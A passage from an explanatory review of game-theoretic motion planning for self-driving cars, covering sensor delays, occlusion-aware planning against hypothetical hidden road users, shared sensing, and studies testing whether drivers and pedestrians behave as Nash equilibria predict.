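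A lost track is a milder failure, in which the software briefly stops following a road user and then detects them again as someone new. The planner recovers the position at once but loses everything it had inferred about that person. In the earlier left-turn example, its estimate that the slowing driver would turn would drop from 80% back to the initial 50%. The planner also loses its warm start, so the solver may settle on a different equilibrium from the one both cars had been following. The usual remedy is to continue the track using predicted motion, but this works only briefly. If the driver might brake or accelerate by up to 3 metres per second squared, the position is uncertain by 1.5 metres in either direction after 1 second and by 6 metres after 2 seconds.

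When sensor data arrives late, the planner solves the game for a scene that has already changed. In half a second, a car at 25 metres per second moves 12.5 metres. The software can correct most of this by moving every car forward at its last known speed, but it cannot correct for changes that are not yet in the data. A driver who started braking at 3 metres per second squared half a second ago is now travelling 1.5 metres per second slower than the planner's estimate.

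When the car and a human driver have to take turns, a half-second delay in the planner's information can make both yield, then both go. The driver brakes to let the car through, but for half a second the planner still treats the driver as going, so the car slows to yield. The driver sees the car slow and sets off again, and the planner registers this half a second late too. Each responds correctly to a decision the other has already reversed, and human drivers add delays of their own.

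A complete sensor failure needs separate treatment. *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles*, a 2026 review by Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, treats a sensor outage as a switch to another mode of operation with its own safety rules. It finds that designers mostly handle internal faults after they occur, by switching to a prepared fallback such as a stop, but increasingly prepare several branches in advance for uncertain behaviour by other road users.

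### Whether the other driver has seen the car

In the crossing game, B's driver makes half the adjustment because they see A coming. A driver who has not noticed A makes no adjustment, and the gap falls from 1.78 seconds to 0.89, or to 0.28 if A was planning as the leader. Most of the games described so far assume that everyone can see everyone else, and a car's sensors can test this assumption only indirectly.

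One way to check whether another driver could have seen the car is to trace straight lines between the two vehicles and see whether anything blocks them. *Game-theoretic Occlusion-Aware Motion Planning* (Gupta and Fridovich-Keil, 2023) counts two vehicles as visible to each other if any point on one has a clear line to any point on the other. This test is lenient, because a clear line from the rear bumper does not help a driver who sits 3 metres further forward. It also cannot show whether the driver actually saw the car.

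A self-driving car can use its cameras to estimate which way a person's head is facing. In the camera described above, a head about 15 centimetres wide covers 29 pixels at 20 metres but only 11 at 50 metres, and reflections on the windscreen may hide a driver's head completely. An oncoming car at 25 metres per second covers 50 metres in 2 seconds. Head direction is therefore more useful for a pedestrian at the kerb or a driver waiting at a junction than for the oncoming driver in the left-turn example. A person looking straight at the car may still not be paying attention to it.

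A reaction is better evidence that a driver has noticed the car. Suppose the planner starts with a 90% chance that the driver has noticed it. Suppose also that drivers who have noticed the car slow down within a second 60% of the time, and that drivers who have not do so 5% of the time for other reasons. If the driver slows, Bayes' rule raises the chance to 99%. If the driver does not slow, the chance falls only to 79%, because 40% of drivers who have noticed the car do not slow within a second either. The lack of a reaction therefore does not show whether the driver is assertive or oblivious. The car can inch forward to give the driver something to react to, as Sadigh and colleagues' car did at an intersection.

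### The hidden pursuer

Occlusion occurs when a vehicle, building or hill blocks a sensor's line of sight. *Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst* (Nyberg, Gautier and Tumova, 2026) lists three collisions involving Waymo vehicles in which occlusion played a part. In San Francisco, a city bus hid the passenger car that a Waymo vehicle hit in October 2023, and a delivery truck hid a cyclist in February 2024. In Phoenix in April 2024, an SUV stopped in the next lane hid a car turning left. The injuries were minor, and the reports to the US road safety regulator do not assign blame.

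None of the games described so far can represent a road user the sensors cannot see, because they require the players to be known. Zhang and Fisac (2021), in *Safe Occlusion-aware Autonomous Driving via Game-Theoretic Active Perception*, made the unknown road user a player by assuming that someone is hiding in the blind area and wants to hit the car. The game is therefore zero-sum, like the ones Isaacs studied at RAND, with the self-driving car as the evader and the hidden road user as the pursuer. The assumption is unrealistic but useful, because a plan that avoids a collision with a deliberate attacker also avoids one with an inattentive road user who stays within the speed and acceleration limits assumed for the attacker.

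The pursuer can see everything from the start, but the car sees only itself until the pursuer enters its field of view. After that, the car sees everything too. Zhang and Fisac split the game at the moment the car detects the pursuer and solve the later part first.

After detection, both players can react to each other, so this phase uses feedback strategies. Sometimes it is already too late for the self-driving car to avoid a collision by braking or steering, for example if another car appears 5 metres away at full speed. The capture basin is the set of all combinations of the two players' states from which the pursuer can force a collision, whatever the self-driving car does. For any one state of the self-driving car, the danger zone is the set of pursuer states that would put the two players in the capture basin.

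The car has nothing to react to until it detects the pursuer, so it must commit to a path in advance. This makes the phase before detection open-loop. The pursuer may choose its starting point and route with full knowledge of the car's path, but it wins only if it enters the danger zone undetected, because the car can still escape if it detects the pursuer earlier.

The planner therefore has to track everywhere an undetected pursuer could be, which Zhang and Fisac call the forward hidden set. This set grows over time because a hidden car could be moving, and it shrinks when the car's sensors show that an area is empty. Their main theorem is that the car can guarantee its safety if and only if it has a path that avoids known obstacles and keeps the hidden set from ever overlapping the danger zone.

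A junction with a blocked view illustrates the test. The self-driving car approaches at 15 metres per second and can brake at 8 metres per second squared, so it needs 14 metres to stop. While it is further away than that, it can still stop for anything in the side road. At 14 metres it must decide whether to stop or cross. If the junction is 10 metres across, the car must travel 24 metres to clear it, which takes 1.6 seconds. A hidden car limited to the same speed could also cover 24 metres in that time, so the danger zone at that moment is roughly the last 24 metres of the side road. If the self-driving car can see that stretch by then and it is empty, it may go.

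Earlier methods were stricter. They required the self-driving car's path to avoid the hidden road user's reachable set, which is every state it could be in at a given time, over the whole planning period. In 3 seconds, the hidden car in this example could travel 45 metres and be anywhere in the junction. The planner would therefore reject every path through the junction, even though the self-driving car will have a much better view before it has to commit. Zhang and Fisac argue that the self-driving car needs a response to each thing the hidden car might do, rather than one path that avoids them all, because it will see which one is happening.

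### From theorem to planner

Their planner builds a path from waypoints half a second apart. For each new waypoint, it predicts what the sensors will see from the path so far, updates the hidden set and computes the danger zone. It keeps the waypoint only if the hidden set and the danger zone do not overlap. It then picks the remaining path that makes the most progress.

The predicted view may be wrong, for example because a van has parked in the way, so the planner repeats the test just before each step, using what the sensors have actually seen. If the step fails the test, the car switches to an evasive manoeuvre, which the previous test guaranteed would exist. It returns to normal planning once it reaches a safe state, such as being stopped in its own lane.

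The exact capture basin, or danger zone, takes too long to compute while driving, so the planner approximates it by considering only a few evasive manoeuvres, such as full braking or full acceleration. Leaving out other escape routes makes the estimated zone larger than the real one, so the error is on the safe side.

Zhang and Fisac tried the planner in three simulated scenes, next to one that avoided the whole reachable set:

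- **Blind summit.** The car drove towards the top of a hill at 30 metres per second, with a stationary obstacle possibly on the far side. The new planner kept a higher speed, because it took into account that the view would open up as the car climbed.
- **T-junction.** Parked trucks hid part of the oncoming traffic. When a hidden car came into view late, the self-driving car accelerated and crossed ahead of it. When one appeared earlier, it stopped, waited and then went. The older planner always froze before the junction.
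- **Overtaking a truck.** The car first dropped back to see past the truck, then moved out and held its speed for a while so that it could still return. In one run it completed the manoeuvre, and in another it saw oncoming traffic and pulled back in. The older planner stayed behind the truck.

Nobody programmed the car to drop back for a better view. The planner found that this led to more progress later.

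These demonstrations had only one or two runs each, so they show that the method can work but not how often it fails. The simulator also supplied the exact state of every visible vehicle. The kind of delay described above would weaken the guarantee. On the blind summit, a car that can see 40 metres of road and starts braking instantly at 8 metres per second squared can safely travel at 25 metres per second. With half a second of latency, the safe speed drops to 21.6 metres per second.

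The guarantee also depends on the assumed limits. In the T-junction test, hidden cars kept to 15 metres per second, so the guarantee would not cover a car travelling at 20.

The most discussed assumption is that there is only one pursuer. The planner handles any other hidden road users with the older method, avoiding their entire reachable sets. It stays safe with any number of hidden road users but gets the benefit of the game for only one at a time. At a junction with blind corners on both sides, the car would therefore be nearly as hesitant on one side as it was with the older method. Zhang and Fisac say that the analysis extends to several pursuers, though this makes it more complex.

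### Hidden players who are not attackers

Gupta and Fridovich-Keil object that most hidden drivers are ordinary people with their own objectives, that there may be several of them, and that the two-phase pursuit game takes too long to solve in real time. They propose a general-sum game instead, in which the players use open-loop strategies while they cannot see each other and feedback strategies while they can.

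Their solver works backwards through the periods, using the value each player can expect at the start of one period as the final cost of the period before it. A driver behind a truck therefore takes into account that the oncoming driver will soon be visible. When each player can see the others depends on the paths, which are not yet known, so the solver starts with guessed paths, works out who is visible when, solves a linear-quadratic approximation and repeats, like the iterative method of Fridovich-Keil and colleagues.

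In a simulated overtaking game with a truck and an oncoming car, all 75 runs ended in a successful manoeuvre. A version that let the drivers see through the truck overtook most aggressively, one that blocked their view throughout was the most cautious, and one that mixed the two fell in between. In a second test, a parked bus hid two cars from each other until they reached an intersection, and all 94 runs converged. In one example, one car sped up and crossed before the other arrived.

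That second result assumes that players who cannot see each other still know how many players there are and where everyone was when the occlusion began. The driver who sped up was avoiding a car that had never been in view, but the driver knew its starting position from the game's setup. The model therefore suits a car that disappears behind a truck and will come out again, but not one that nobody has detected yet. The method also requires that either all the players can see each other or none can.

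Qiu and Fridovich-Keil's planner accounts for uncertainty about whether there are hidden vehicles. It models one game with hidden vehicles and one without, and gives each a probability. Until a set time, when the view is due to clear, the car must use the same controls in both games. After that, it follows the plan that matches what its sensors detect. In a simulated junction where a visible car was braking for hidden ones, this planner kept about 1 metre further from the hidden cars than a planner that ignored them. In tests with up to eight players, the assumed probability made little difference. The time at which the view cleared had a larger effect, because players stayed careful for longer when it cleared later.

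Other recent work still plans for the worst case but tries to be less pessimistic. Nyberg and colleagues plan along a tree of possible observations. One branch covers the expected case, in which no hidden road user emerges, and the others keep a safe response ready in case one does. Their guarantee covers hidden road users who obey the traffic rules, and it assumes the car correctly detects everything in its line of sight. *OcclusionCBF* (2026) checks a backup manoeuvre against the places where hidden obstacles could be, without treating those obstacles as players in a game.

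In *Worst-Case Hidden-Vehicle Trajectory Search in Spatiotemporal Occlusion Regions*, Tan, Lei and Ukkusuri (2026) search for the hidden vehicle that would do the most harm even after the car makes its best response. They use earlier sensor frames to rule out impossible ones. For example, a vehicle cannot be behind a van now if getting there would have meant crossing open road that the car was watching a second ago. In eight recorded scenes from Waymo's public data, extending this memory from 1 earlier frame to 20 removed 18% of the possible hidden vehicles and 22% of the possible hidden pedestrians. In six of the scenes, the search found a law-abiding hidden vehicle that would have hit the car if the car had stuck to its plan, but the car could avoid all six by reacting. In the other two scenes, the search found none within its time limit.

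Each player can also be in the other's blind area, so both have to work to find each other. *Online Competitive Information Gathering for Partially Observable Trajectory Games* (2025) describes two simulated drones playing tag, each with a camera that points in its direction of flight. When a drone turns away from its opponent, the opponent's position becomes harder to measure, so the drone's route affects what it knows as well as where it ends up.

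### Borrowing another vehicle's view

In shared sensing, vehicles and roadside units send each other sensor data by radio, so a car behind a truck could get the truck's data about the road ahead. The game remains noncooperative, since nobody has promised to yield, but the players' information changes.

A roadside camera can show the car a driver around the corner who still cannot see the car. The planner should assume that this driver will not react until the two have a clear view of each other. If it instead adds the driver to an ordinary game with full visibility, it would predict that the driver will make room for a car the driver cannot see.

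Because radio capacity is limited, *Situation-aware Autonomous Driving Decision Making with Cooperative Perception on Demand* (Liu, 2024) lets the car decide when to request sensor data from other vehicles. The planner incurs a small penalty for each request and receives a reward for asking when the vehicle in front behaves oddly or a collision is near. It treats the problem as decision-making under uncertainty rather than as a game. In the main test, the car followed another vehicle towards a T-junction where a third was approaching unseen. When the leader slowed for no visible reason, the car requested its view, found the third vehicle and braked early. Over 100 simulated trials, it kept a larger distance than a car without shared sensing and did almost as well as one that received the data all the time. Liu assumed that the data arrived without delay.

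Guo and colleagues tested how delays and location errors in data from roadside units affect a simulated car. They used routes that the car could drive without any violation when its perception was perfect. They either delayed the data by 0.5 to 1 second or added errors to the sender's estimate of its own location, of up to 0.6 metres in each direction and 0.6 degrees of rotation. The rotation error alone can shift the reported position of an object 50 metres away by half a metre. The table gives the driving score out of 100, with the share of routes that had a collision in brackets.

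| How the data are combined | Normal | Delayed | Wrong location |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw sensor data (early fusion) | 77.1 (26.3%) | 72.9 (31.6%) | 64.2 (42.1%) |
| Finished detections (late fusion) | 78.9 (26.3%) | 71.2 (36.8%) | 74.3 (31.6%) |
| Partly processed data (F-Cooper) | 75.9 (31.6%) | 71.2 (31.6%) | 62.5 (42.1%) |
| Partly processed data (V2X-ViT) | 81.0 (26.3%) | 65.1 (42.1%) | 77.2 (26.3%) |
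| No sharing | 69.1 (36.8%) | – | – |

Every shared system beat the car on its own when the data was good, but some did worse than no sharing when the data was bad. V2X-ViT, the best system under normal conditions, was the worst of the four when the data arrived late. The collision rates are all consistent with a total of 19 routes, so the change from 26.3% to 42.1% is a change from 5 routes to 8, and the exact ranking may be luck. The conditions were also favourable to sharing, because the simulator placed a new roadside unit 12 metres ahead of the car every 5 seconds.

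Late data mostly led the car to miss vehicles, which removes players from a game, while wrong locations mostly led it to misplace them, which changes the game's starting state. In one of the collisions, the system detected a hidden pedestrian in time but put them in the wrong place, and the car did not slow down.

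## Do drivers and pedestrians behave as the equilibrium says?

Even with perfect sensors, a game-theoretic planner can be wrong about what people will do, because it assumes that everyone nearby will play their part in an equilibrium. Two research groups have compared such predictions with records of human behaviour. One studied encounters between drivers and pedestrians and concluded that people do not play the Nash equilibrium. The other studied encounters between drivers and found that a Nash game predicted their movements better than four alternatives.

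### Thirty-two pairs at a crossing

For *Driver-Pedestrian Interactions at Unsignalized Crossings Are Not in Line With the Nash Equilibrium* (2023), Kalantari, Yang and colleagues linked two simulators at the University of Leeds so that a driver and a pedestrian could meet on the same virtual street. The driver sat in a car on a moving platform. The pedestrian walked around a room with the street projected onto its walls and floor. The driver saw the pedestrian as pink spheres that moved with the pedestrian's body.

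Each of 32 pairs of drivers and pedestrians met 40 times. The pedestrian waited behind a bus stop until a tone sounded, then stepped to the kerb, which took about a second. The car was then 2 to 6 seconds from the crossing. Half of the encounters were at a zebra crossing, where pedestrians in Britain have priority, and half were at an unmarked spot. The researchers told both participants to imagine being late for an important meeting while still wanting to stay safe.

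At the zebra crossing, every pedestrian went first whenever the car was at least 4 seconds away, and 9 of the 32 went first every time. At the unmarked spot, three pedestrians never went first. Even with the longest gap, pedestrians there went first only a little over 80% of the time.

*Modelling vehicle-pedestrian interactions at unsignalised locations employing game-theoretic models* (Kalantari, 2023), a doctoral thesis that covers the same experiment, also reports that a questionnaire measure of social value orientation did not significantly predict who went first. No participant scored as individualistic or competitive, so the result may not hold for people who do.

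### Four games and a formula

Kalantari and colleagues used four game models to try to predict whether the driver or the pedestrian would go first, combining two payoff tables with two ways of solving them. The original table, from Wu and colleagues, includes the risk of a conflict, which rises as the car gets closer in time, and the seconds each person loses by waiting. It leaves out priority, so the prediction is the same with or without a zebra crossing. The revised table makes going first riskier for whoever lacks priority and adds a penalty when both wait.

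They solved each table for its mixed Nash equilibrium, in which both players randomise, and again with a method from psychology called the dual accumulator. For comparison, they added a logit model, a standard statistical formula that involves no game:

probability that the pedestrian goes first = 1/(1 + e^(−*U*)).

*U* is a weighted sum of the time gap and how long the pedestrian has been waiting, plus a constant that differs between the two kinds of crossing.

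### Same payoffs, opposite predictions

A small example shows why the solution method matters so much. Suppose a pedestrian and a driver meet at a zebra crossing with the payoffs from the game of chicken, except that if both go, they have a near miss instead of a crash. The near miss is as bad as a 6-second delay for the pedestrian and a 12-second delay for the driver, who would be at fault.

In the mixed equilibrium, the pedestrian goes with the probability *p* that makes going and yielding equally good for the driver:

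−12*p* = −2*p* − 3(1 − *p*), so *p* = 3/13, or 23%.

The same calculation with the pedestrian's payoffs gives the driver a 3/7 (43%) probability of going. The driver goes almost twice as often as the pedestrian, despite having twice as much to lose from a near miss, because each player's probability depends only on the other player's payoffs. Kalantari and colleagues call this an inherent limitation of the method.

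Golman, Bhatia and Kane proposed the dual accumulator in 2020 as a model of how people think their way through a game. Each player keeps a running value for every action, both their own and the other player's. In the version that Kalantari and colleagues used, each step of thought updates these values:

new value = *γ* × old value + (1 − *γ*) × expected payoff.

The expected payoff depends on how likely the other player currently seems to be to go. The probability of each action is then proportional to e^(*λ* × value), so a higher *λ* means that people choose the better action more reliably. With *γ* = 0.5, *λ* = 1 and no initial preference, the zebra-crossing example develops as follows:

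| Step of thought | Pedestrian goes | Driver goes |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 44% | 15% |
| 2 | 70% | 10% |
| 3 | 83% | 2% |
| 4 | 90% | 0.3% |
| End | 95% | Almost 0% |

At first the near miss discourages both the driver and the pedestrian from going. The driver has more to lose and so backs off faster. This makes it safer for the pedestrian to go, which gives the driver more reason to yield. The outcome is close to what pedestrians and drivers did at the zebra crossing when the gap was long.

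The players reason through these steps before anyone moves, and the steps do not correspond to seconds on the road. Still, a pedestrian who faces a harder decision should take longer to set off. Across 823 encounters, the correlation between the number of steps in the model and the pedestrian's delay was only 0.21.

### What the comparison shows

The following results are from the thesis. The error is the root mean squared difference between the predicted and observed probability that the pedestrian goes first. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) measures how well a model fits, with a penalty for each free parameter. A lower BIC is better.

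| Model | Error, zebra | Error, unmarked | Free parameters | BIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash, original payoffs (baseline) | 0.262 | 0.339 | 96 | 1,778 |
| Nash, revised payoffs | 0.237 | 0.568 | 160 | 2,810 |
| Dual accumulator, original payoffs | 0.209 | 0.290 | 99 | 1,667 |
| Dual accumulator, revised payoffs | 0.088 | 0.139 | 162 | 1,541 |
| Logit | 0.150 | 0.195 | 128 | 1,544 |

The dual accumulator with revised payoffs had the lowest error at both kinds of crossing. According to the article, its error was 70% lower than the baseline's at the zebra crossing and 67% lower at the unmarked spot. The errors in the thesis give smaller reductions of 66% and 59%.

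The baseline was weak because it could not tell a zebra crossing from an unmarked road. A fairer test keeps the payoffs the same and changes only how the game is solved. Switching from Nash to the dual accumulator cut the error by 20% and 14% with the original payoffs, and by 63% and 76% with the revised payoffs.

The logit model also beat both Nash models at both kinds of crossing, even though it doesn't represent the driver's choices. By BIC it practically tied with the best game model, which had 34 more parameters. The game model had five parameters for each pair plus two shared by all pairs, or one parameter for every eight encounters. Kalantari and colleagues warn against judging models with different numbers of parameters by accuracy alone. They also measured the errors on the same encounters they used to fit the models, which favours flexible models.

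Extra parameters do not fully explain the differences in fit, since Nash with revised payoffs had 160 parameters and fitted worst. However, Kalantari and colleagues had narrowed the allowed ranges of its parameters to stop the mixed-equilibrium formula from giving probabilities below 0 or above 1.

They also left out the pure equilibria, in which one player always goes and the other always yields. Nine pedestrians went first in every zebra-crossing encounter, as one of the pure equilibria predicts. The experiment is good evidence against the mixed equilibrium of these two payoff tables, which is a narrower claim than the one in the article's title. The pure equilibria would still need a rule for who goes first, and they could not explain why some pedestrians went first at a given gap on some occasions but not on others.

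### The same models on real streets

Kalantari then tested the models on two real zebra crossings in Leeds. Sensors on lamp posts recorded each site for a week in May 2022, and 562 encounters between one car and one or two pedestrians remained after video checks. Each person appeared only once, so each model used a single set of two to four parameters for everyone.

Most of the differences between the models disappeared when each predicted probability was compared with what the pedestrian actually did. The baseline Nash model had an error of 0.310, the two dual-accumulator models 0.300 and 0.305, and the logit model 0.314. Only the Nash model with revised payoffs was clearly worse, at 0.356.

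Kalantari suggests that the gaps narrowed because the models no longer had to fit individuals. Another likely reason is that both sites had zebra crossings, so it no longer mattered that the baseline ignored them. None of the models predicted the real crossings well when Kalantari kept the parameters from the simulator instead of refitting them. A planner tuned on simulator data could therefore be badly wrong about real pedestrians, even if the general form of its model is right.

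### Equilibrium with mistakes

The dual accumulator's calculation stops when the values no longer change. At that point, each value equals the action's expected payoff, so each player's probabilities are a noisy best response to the other's. Economists call this a quantal response equilibrium. The model that outperformed Nash in the simulator is therefore also an equilibrium model, but it assumes that people make mistakes, and that they make them less often when the loss in payoff is larger. As *λ* rises, the mistakes disappear and the result approaches a Nash equilibrium.

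The amount of noise affects safety. With *λ* = 0.3 in the zebra-crossing example, the pedestrian goes 63% of the time and the driver 17%, so both go in about 11% of encounters. With *λ* = 1, both go in fewer than one encounter in 10,000.

The limited evidence from real traffic favours quantal response over Nash. In a 2022 study that Kalantari and colleagues review, Alsaleh and Sayed modelled cyclists and pedestrians sharing a space, once with a Nash equilibrium and once with a quantal response equilibrium. The quantal response version predicted their paths more accurately. Unlike the crossing models, it treated the encounter as a series of decisions.

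### Thinking only a few steps ahead

Both kinds of equilibrium assume that players reason about each other until they reach a consistent answer, while level-k reasoning assumes that they stop earlier. A level-0 player ignores the other player and might, for example, hold its speed. A level-1 player makes the best response to a level-0 player, a level-2 player to a level-1 player, and so on.

A predict-then-plan car is a level-1 player, because it assumes that others will hold their speed. In the crossing game, where both players want a gap of 2 seconds, it adjusts its arrival by 1.6 seconds. A level-2 player expects the other player to make that adjustment, so it adjusts its own arrival by only 0.32 seconds.

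The result depends on both drivers' levels of reasoning. A level-1 driver and a level-2 driver create a gap of 1.92 seconds, which is nearly ideal. Two level-1 drivers create a gap of 3.2 seconds, far more than either wants, and two level-2 drivers create one of only 0.64 seconds. In the game of chicken, a level-0 player goes, a level-1 player yields and a level-2 player goes. Two level-2 players therefore crash, because each expects the other to yield.

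Kalantari and colleagues cite several studies in which level-k models described drivers' behaviour well. They also cite studies of cognitive hierarchy, a related model in which each player expects to meet a mixture of lower-level players. Nearly all of this work concerns interactions between vehicles. Golman, Bhatia and Kane found that the dual accumulator predicted new choices in economic games more accurately than level-k reasoning, cognitive hierarchy or quantal response. Kalantari and colleagues did not repeat that comparison for road users, so it is still uncertain which of these models works best for traffic.

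### A psychological model of the encounter

All the crossing models above predict only who goes first. In *Explaining human interactions on the road by large-scale integration of computational psychological theory*, Markkula, Lin and colleagues (2023) tried to explain how drivers and pedestrians move during the encounter. They began with five habits known from earlier studies of real traffic and added psychological assumptions until a model could reproduce all five.

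In the simplest version of the model, each person looks half a second ahead and chooses the speed change with the best result, judged by progress, effort, collision risk and priority. The table shows what the model needed to reproduce each habit.

| Observed habit | What the model needed |
|---|---|
| Pedestrians hesitate before crossing in front of a car that is yielding | Looking half a second ahead |
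| Pedestrians start to cross before a yielding car has stopped | Looking half a second ahead |
| Drivers brake harder than necessary and stop well short of the crossing | Long-term planning, and an estimate of how the pedestrian will respond |
| Drivers speed up to show that they will go first | Long-term planning, and an estimate of how the pedestrian will respond |
| Pedestrians hesitate even when the gap is long enough | Imprecise perception, once the model also had to reproduce the other habits |

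Stopping short is especially relevant to game-theoretic planning. In the model, the driver predicts that braking harder will make the pedestrian more likely to cross at once, which saves the driver time. Sadigh and colleagues' planner uses the same kind of reasoning when it chooses a movement for its effect on someone else.

Imprecise perception makes pedestrians hesitate because overestimating the time before a car arrives is more dangerous than underestimating it. Suppose a pedestrian needs 3 seconds to cross, and a car that seems 4 seconds away could really be anywhere from 2 to 6. Crossing could be fatal if the car is 2 seconds away, and the pedestrian gains little if it is 6 seconds away. The possible errors are symmetrical, but they make crossing less attractive on average, so the pedestrian slows down.

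The final model also assumes that people combine noisy observations over time and act only once the evidence for a change is strong enough. Markkula and colleagues found that it needed both assumptions to reproduce an experiment in which 60 people made 7,200 crossing decisions. Some crossed early, while others waited until a yielding car had almost stopped.

The model then predicted the results of the 32-pair experiment without being fitted to them. It captured how the pedestrian's chance of going first changed with the time gap and the zebra crossing. This is a stronger test than fitting 162 parameters to the same encounters.

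The simulated driver and pedestrian each judge what the other will probably do from what would be good for the other and how the other is moving, without computing an equilibrium. The model's drivers speed up less than real drivers do to claim priority. With some parameter settings, simulated people got stuck at a standstill, so Markkula and colleagues removed those settings before making their predictions. They also point out that real people might produce the same behaviour with simple rules of thumb.

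Some of the same researchers had earlier simulated people who look 0.3 seconds ahead and assume that everyone else will keep moving as they are (Lin, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2021, *A Utility Maximization Model of Pedestrian and Driver Interactions*). When two such pedestrians were on a collision course, the one slightly ahead tended to speed up and the other to slow down, as people did in laboratory studies. Since simple rules can produce orderly yielding, it is weak evidence that people reason their way to an equilibrium.

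Researchers have developed similar alternatives for drivers. *A model of dyadic merging interactions explains human drivers' behavior* (Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink, 2024) models two merging drivers who respond to perceived risk and communicate with each other, without assuming that either is rational. *Modelling communication-enabled traffic interactions* argues that understanding traffic will require models that go beyond game theory.

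### A Nash game fitted to 819 vehicles

The strongest evidence for the Nash equilibrium comes from an intersection game that Khakpour and colleagues published in October 2026. They used recordings of evening rush-hour traffic at four intersections in Washington, D.C., three of them with traffic lights. For each of 819 vehicles, they estimated up to ten parameters, such as preferred speed and the importance of keeping a gap. The fitted game reproduced the vehicles' paths with an average error of 1.00 metre.

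That figure shows how well the game can fit known drivers. To test whether it could predict unknown ones, Khakpour and colleagues held back another 96 vehicles and gave each the average parameters of similar vehicles, grouped by type of turn and by whether the intersection had lights. They then used the game to predict about 8 seconds of movement from the vehicles' starting positions, speeds and routes, with no further observations. They also cross-validated the game on the original 819 vehicles, repeatedly setting aside a tenth of the recorded scenes and predicting them from the rest.

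They compared the game with four other models:

- **Independent planning.** Each driver has the same costs as in the game but treats everyone else's path as fixed. This amounts to giving every driver a predict-then-plan system.
- **Cooperative planning.** All the drivers together minimise the sum of their costs.
- **Inverse reinforcement learning.** The model learns one reward function from the recordings and uses it for every driver.
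- **SUMO.** This widely used traffic simulator relies on written rules for following other cars and giving way.

The table shows the average position errors in metres when the models knew only each vehicle's route.

| Model | 96 held-out vehicles | 819 vehicles, cross-validated | 521 with someone nearby | 298 with nobody nearby |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash game | 7.42 | 7.45 | 7.62 | 7.16 |
| Independent planning | 7.79 | 7.78 | 8.09 | 7.23 |
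| Cooperative planning | 7.91 | 7.77 | 8.04 | 7.31 |
| Inverse reinforcement learning | 8.03 | 8.38 | 8.55 | 8.10 |
| SUMO | 11.69 | 11.06 | 10.68 | 11.72 |

The comparison with independent planning is the most informative, because the two models differ only in whether drivers expect others to react. The Nash game's error was 0.47 metres lower for vehicles with an interaction partner within 20 metres, but only 0.07 metres lower for vehicles without one. An unrelated advantage, such as a better model of steering, should have reduced the error by a similar amount in both groups. Khakpour and colleagues conclude that drivers anticipate each other while pursuing their own objectives.

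However, the advantage is only about 6% of the error for vehicles with a partner, and far larger errors remain whichever way the drivers reason. About 90% of the game's squared error lies along the vehicle's path, so its errors are mostly in timing, partly because the recordings do not show when the lights changed. The errors also grow over time. They averaged only 0.91 metres in the first 3 seconds, and a planner on the road would correct its predictions long before 8 seconds had passed.

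The advantage also disappeared when the models were given each vehicle's final position. All five then had errors between 4.09 and 4.41 metres on the held-out vehicles, and none of the differences was significant. Cooperative planning had the lowest error and Nash the fourth lowest.

Khakpour and colleagues treat the equilibrium as a computational tool, not a theory of how drivers think, so their model only has to produce roughly the same movements that people make. Drivers could produce those movements through habit, rules of thumb or the processes in Markkula and colleagues' model.

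### What ordinary driving cannot reveal

The recordings contain few close encounters. Khakpour and colleagues' game includes a penalty for crossing vehicles that are on course to come very close within the next 1.5 seconds. The penalty is proportional to e^(−*d*²/18), where *d* is the predicted distance between the vehicles in metres. This equals 0.61 at 3 metres but only 0.01 at 9 metres. In the recordings, the predicted distance was typically 9 to 13 metres, so the penalty was almost zero whatever its weight. The data therefore could not be used to estimate how much drivers care about avoiding a conflict.

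Khakpour and colleagues tested how much this matters by taking 12 recorded pairs of vehicles and shifting their timing so that the two vehicles in each pair would reach the same point within 2 seconds of each other. This gave 93 tight conflicts. The game controlled both vehicles and replanned every half second. Collisions occurred in 43% of the conflicts when the conflict weight was 100, and in 12% when it was 1,000.

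The remaining collisions happened because the game's penalty for contact had a maximum. Once two vehicles were very close, braking reduced a vehicle's payoff more than the contact penalty did. Khakpour and colleagues replaced the penalty with a much stiffer barrier that followed the vehicles' rectangular outlines, and no collisions occurred in the 93 conflicts.

With the new weights, the game predicted ordinary driving slightly better, with the cross-validated error falling from 7.45 to 7.29 metres. Two versions of the game can be almost equally accurate in normal traffic but behave very differently in the encounters where an error would do the most harm. The collision-free version is safer, but its settings came partly from safety targets, so its success does not show how real drivers would act in those conflicts.

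### Do the two results conflict?

The studies reach different verdicts on Nash, but they tested it in different ways.

| | Kalantari and colleagues | Khakpour and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| People | Drivers and pedestrians told to hurry | Drivers in ordinary traffic, mostly at traffic lights |
| Prediction | Who goes first | Each vehicle's position over time |
| Kind of Nash equilibrium | Mixed, with a single choice each | Local, with continuous movement and no randomising |
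| Main rivals | Dual accumulator, logit | Independent and cooperative planning, inverse reinforcement learning, SUMO |
| Data for scoring | The encounters used for fitting | Vehicles left out of the fitting |

Both results can be true. People may anticipate one another, which would explain why the Nash game does better than independent planning. They may also make mistakes, which would explain why the dual accumulator does better than the mixed equilibrium. A quantal response equilibrium includes both anticipation and mistakes.

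Khakpour and colleagues did not compare their game with one in which drivers make random mistakes, and such a model might predict the Washington traffic even better. Kalantari and colleagues tested only one model in which each person ignores the other's reactions, the logit formula. It performed well, which suggests that the time gap and the road markings may be enough to predict who goes first in a simple encounter.

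The difference in the kind of equilibrium matters most for a planner. Most game-theoretic planners use solvers that look for a local equilibrium like the one Khakpour and colleagues used, so the failure of the mixed equilibrium at a crossing is not direct evidence against them. But the Washington study provides little evidence about whether such a solver correctly predicts who goes first. The 96 held-out vehicles included only 8 pairs in which one vehicle waited for a gap left by another, compared with 35 in which one followed the other. When given the end points, the game predicted the order correctly in 7 of those 8 pairs.

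The most useful next test would be to compare how well several kinds of equilibrium predict the order in which people go, and how they move, in close encounters without traffic lights. It would use people whose data had not been used to fit the models. Khakpour and colleagues plan to calibrate their game on closer conflicts and extend it to pedestrians and self-driving cars.

Both studies also recorded people interacting with other people. A pedestrian may treat a self-driving car differently, especially after learning how it reacts. Researchers have begun to examine this in a field trial with a real vehicle.

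## Pedestrians who learn that the car always yields

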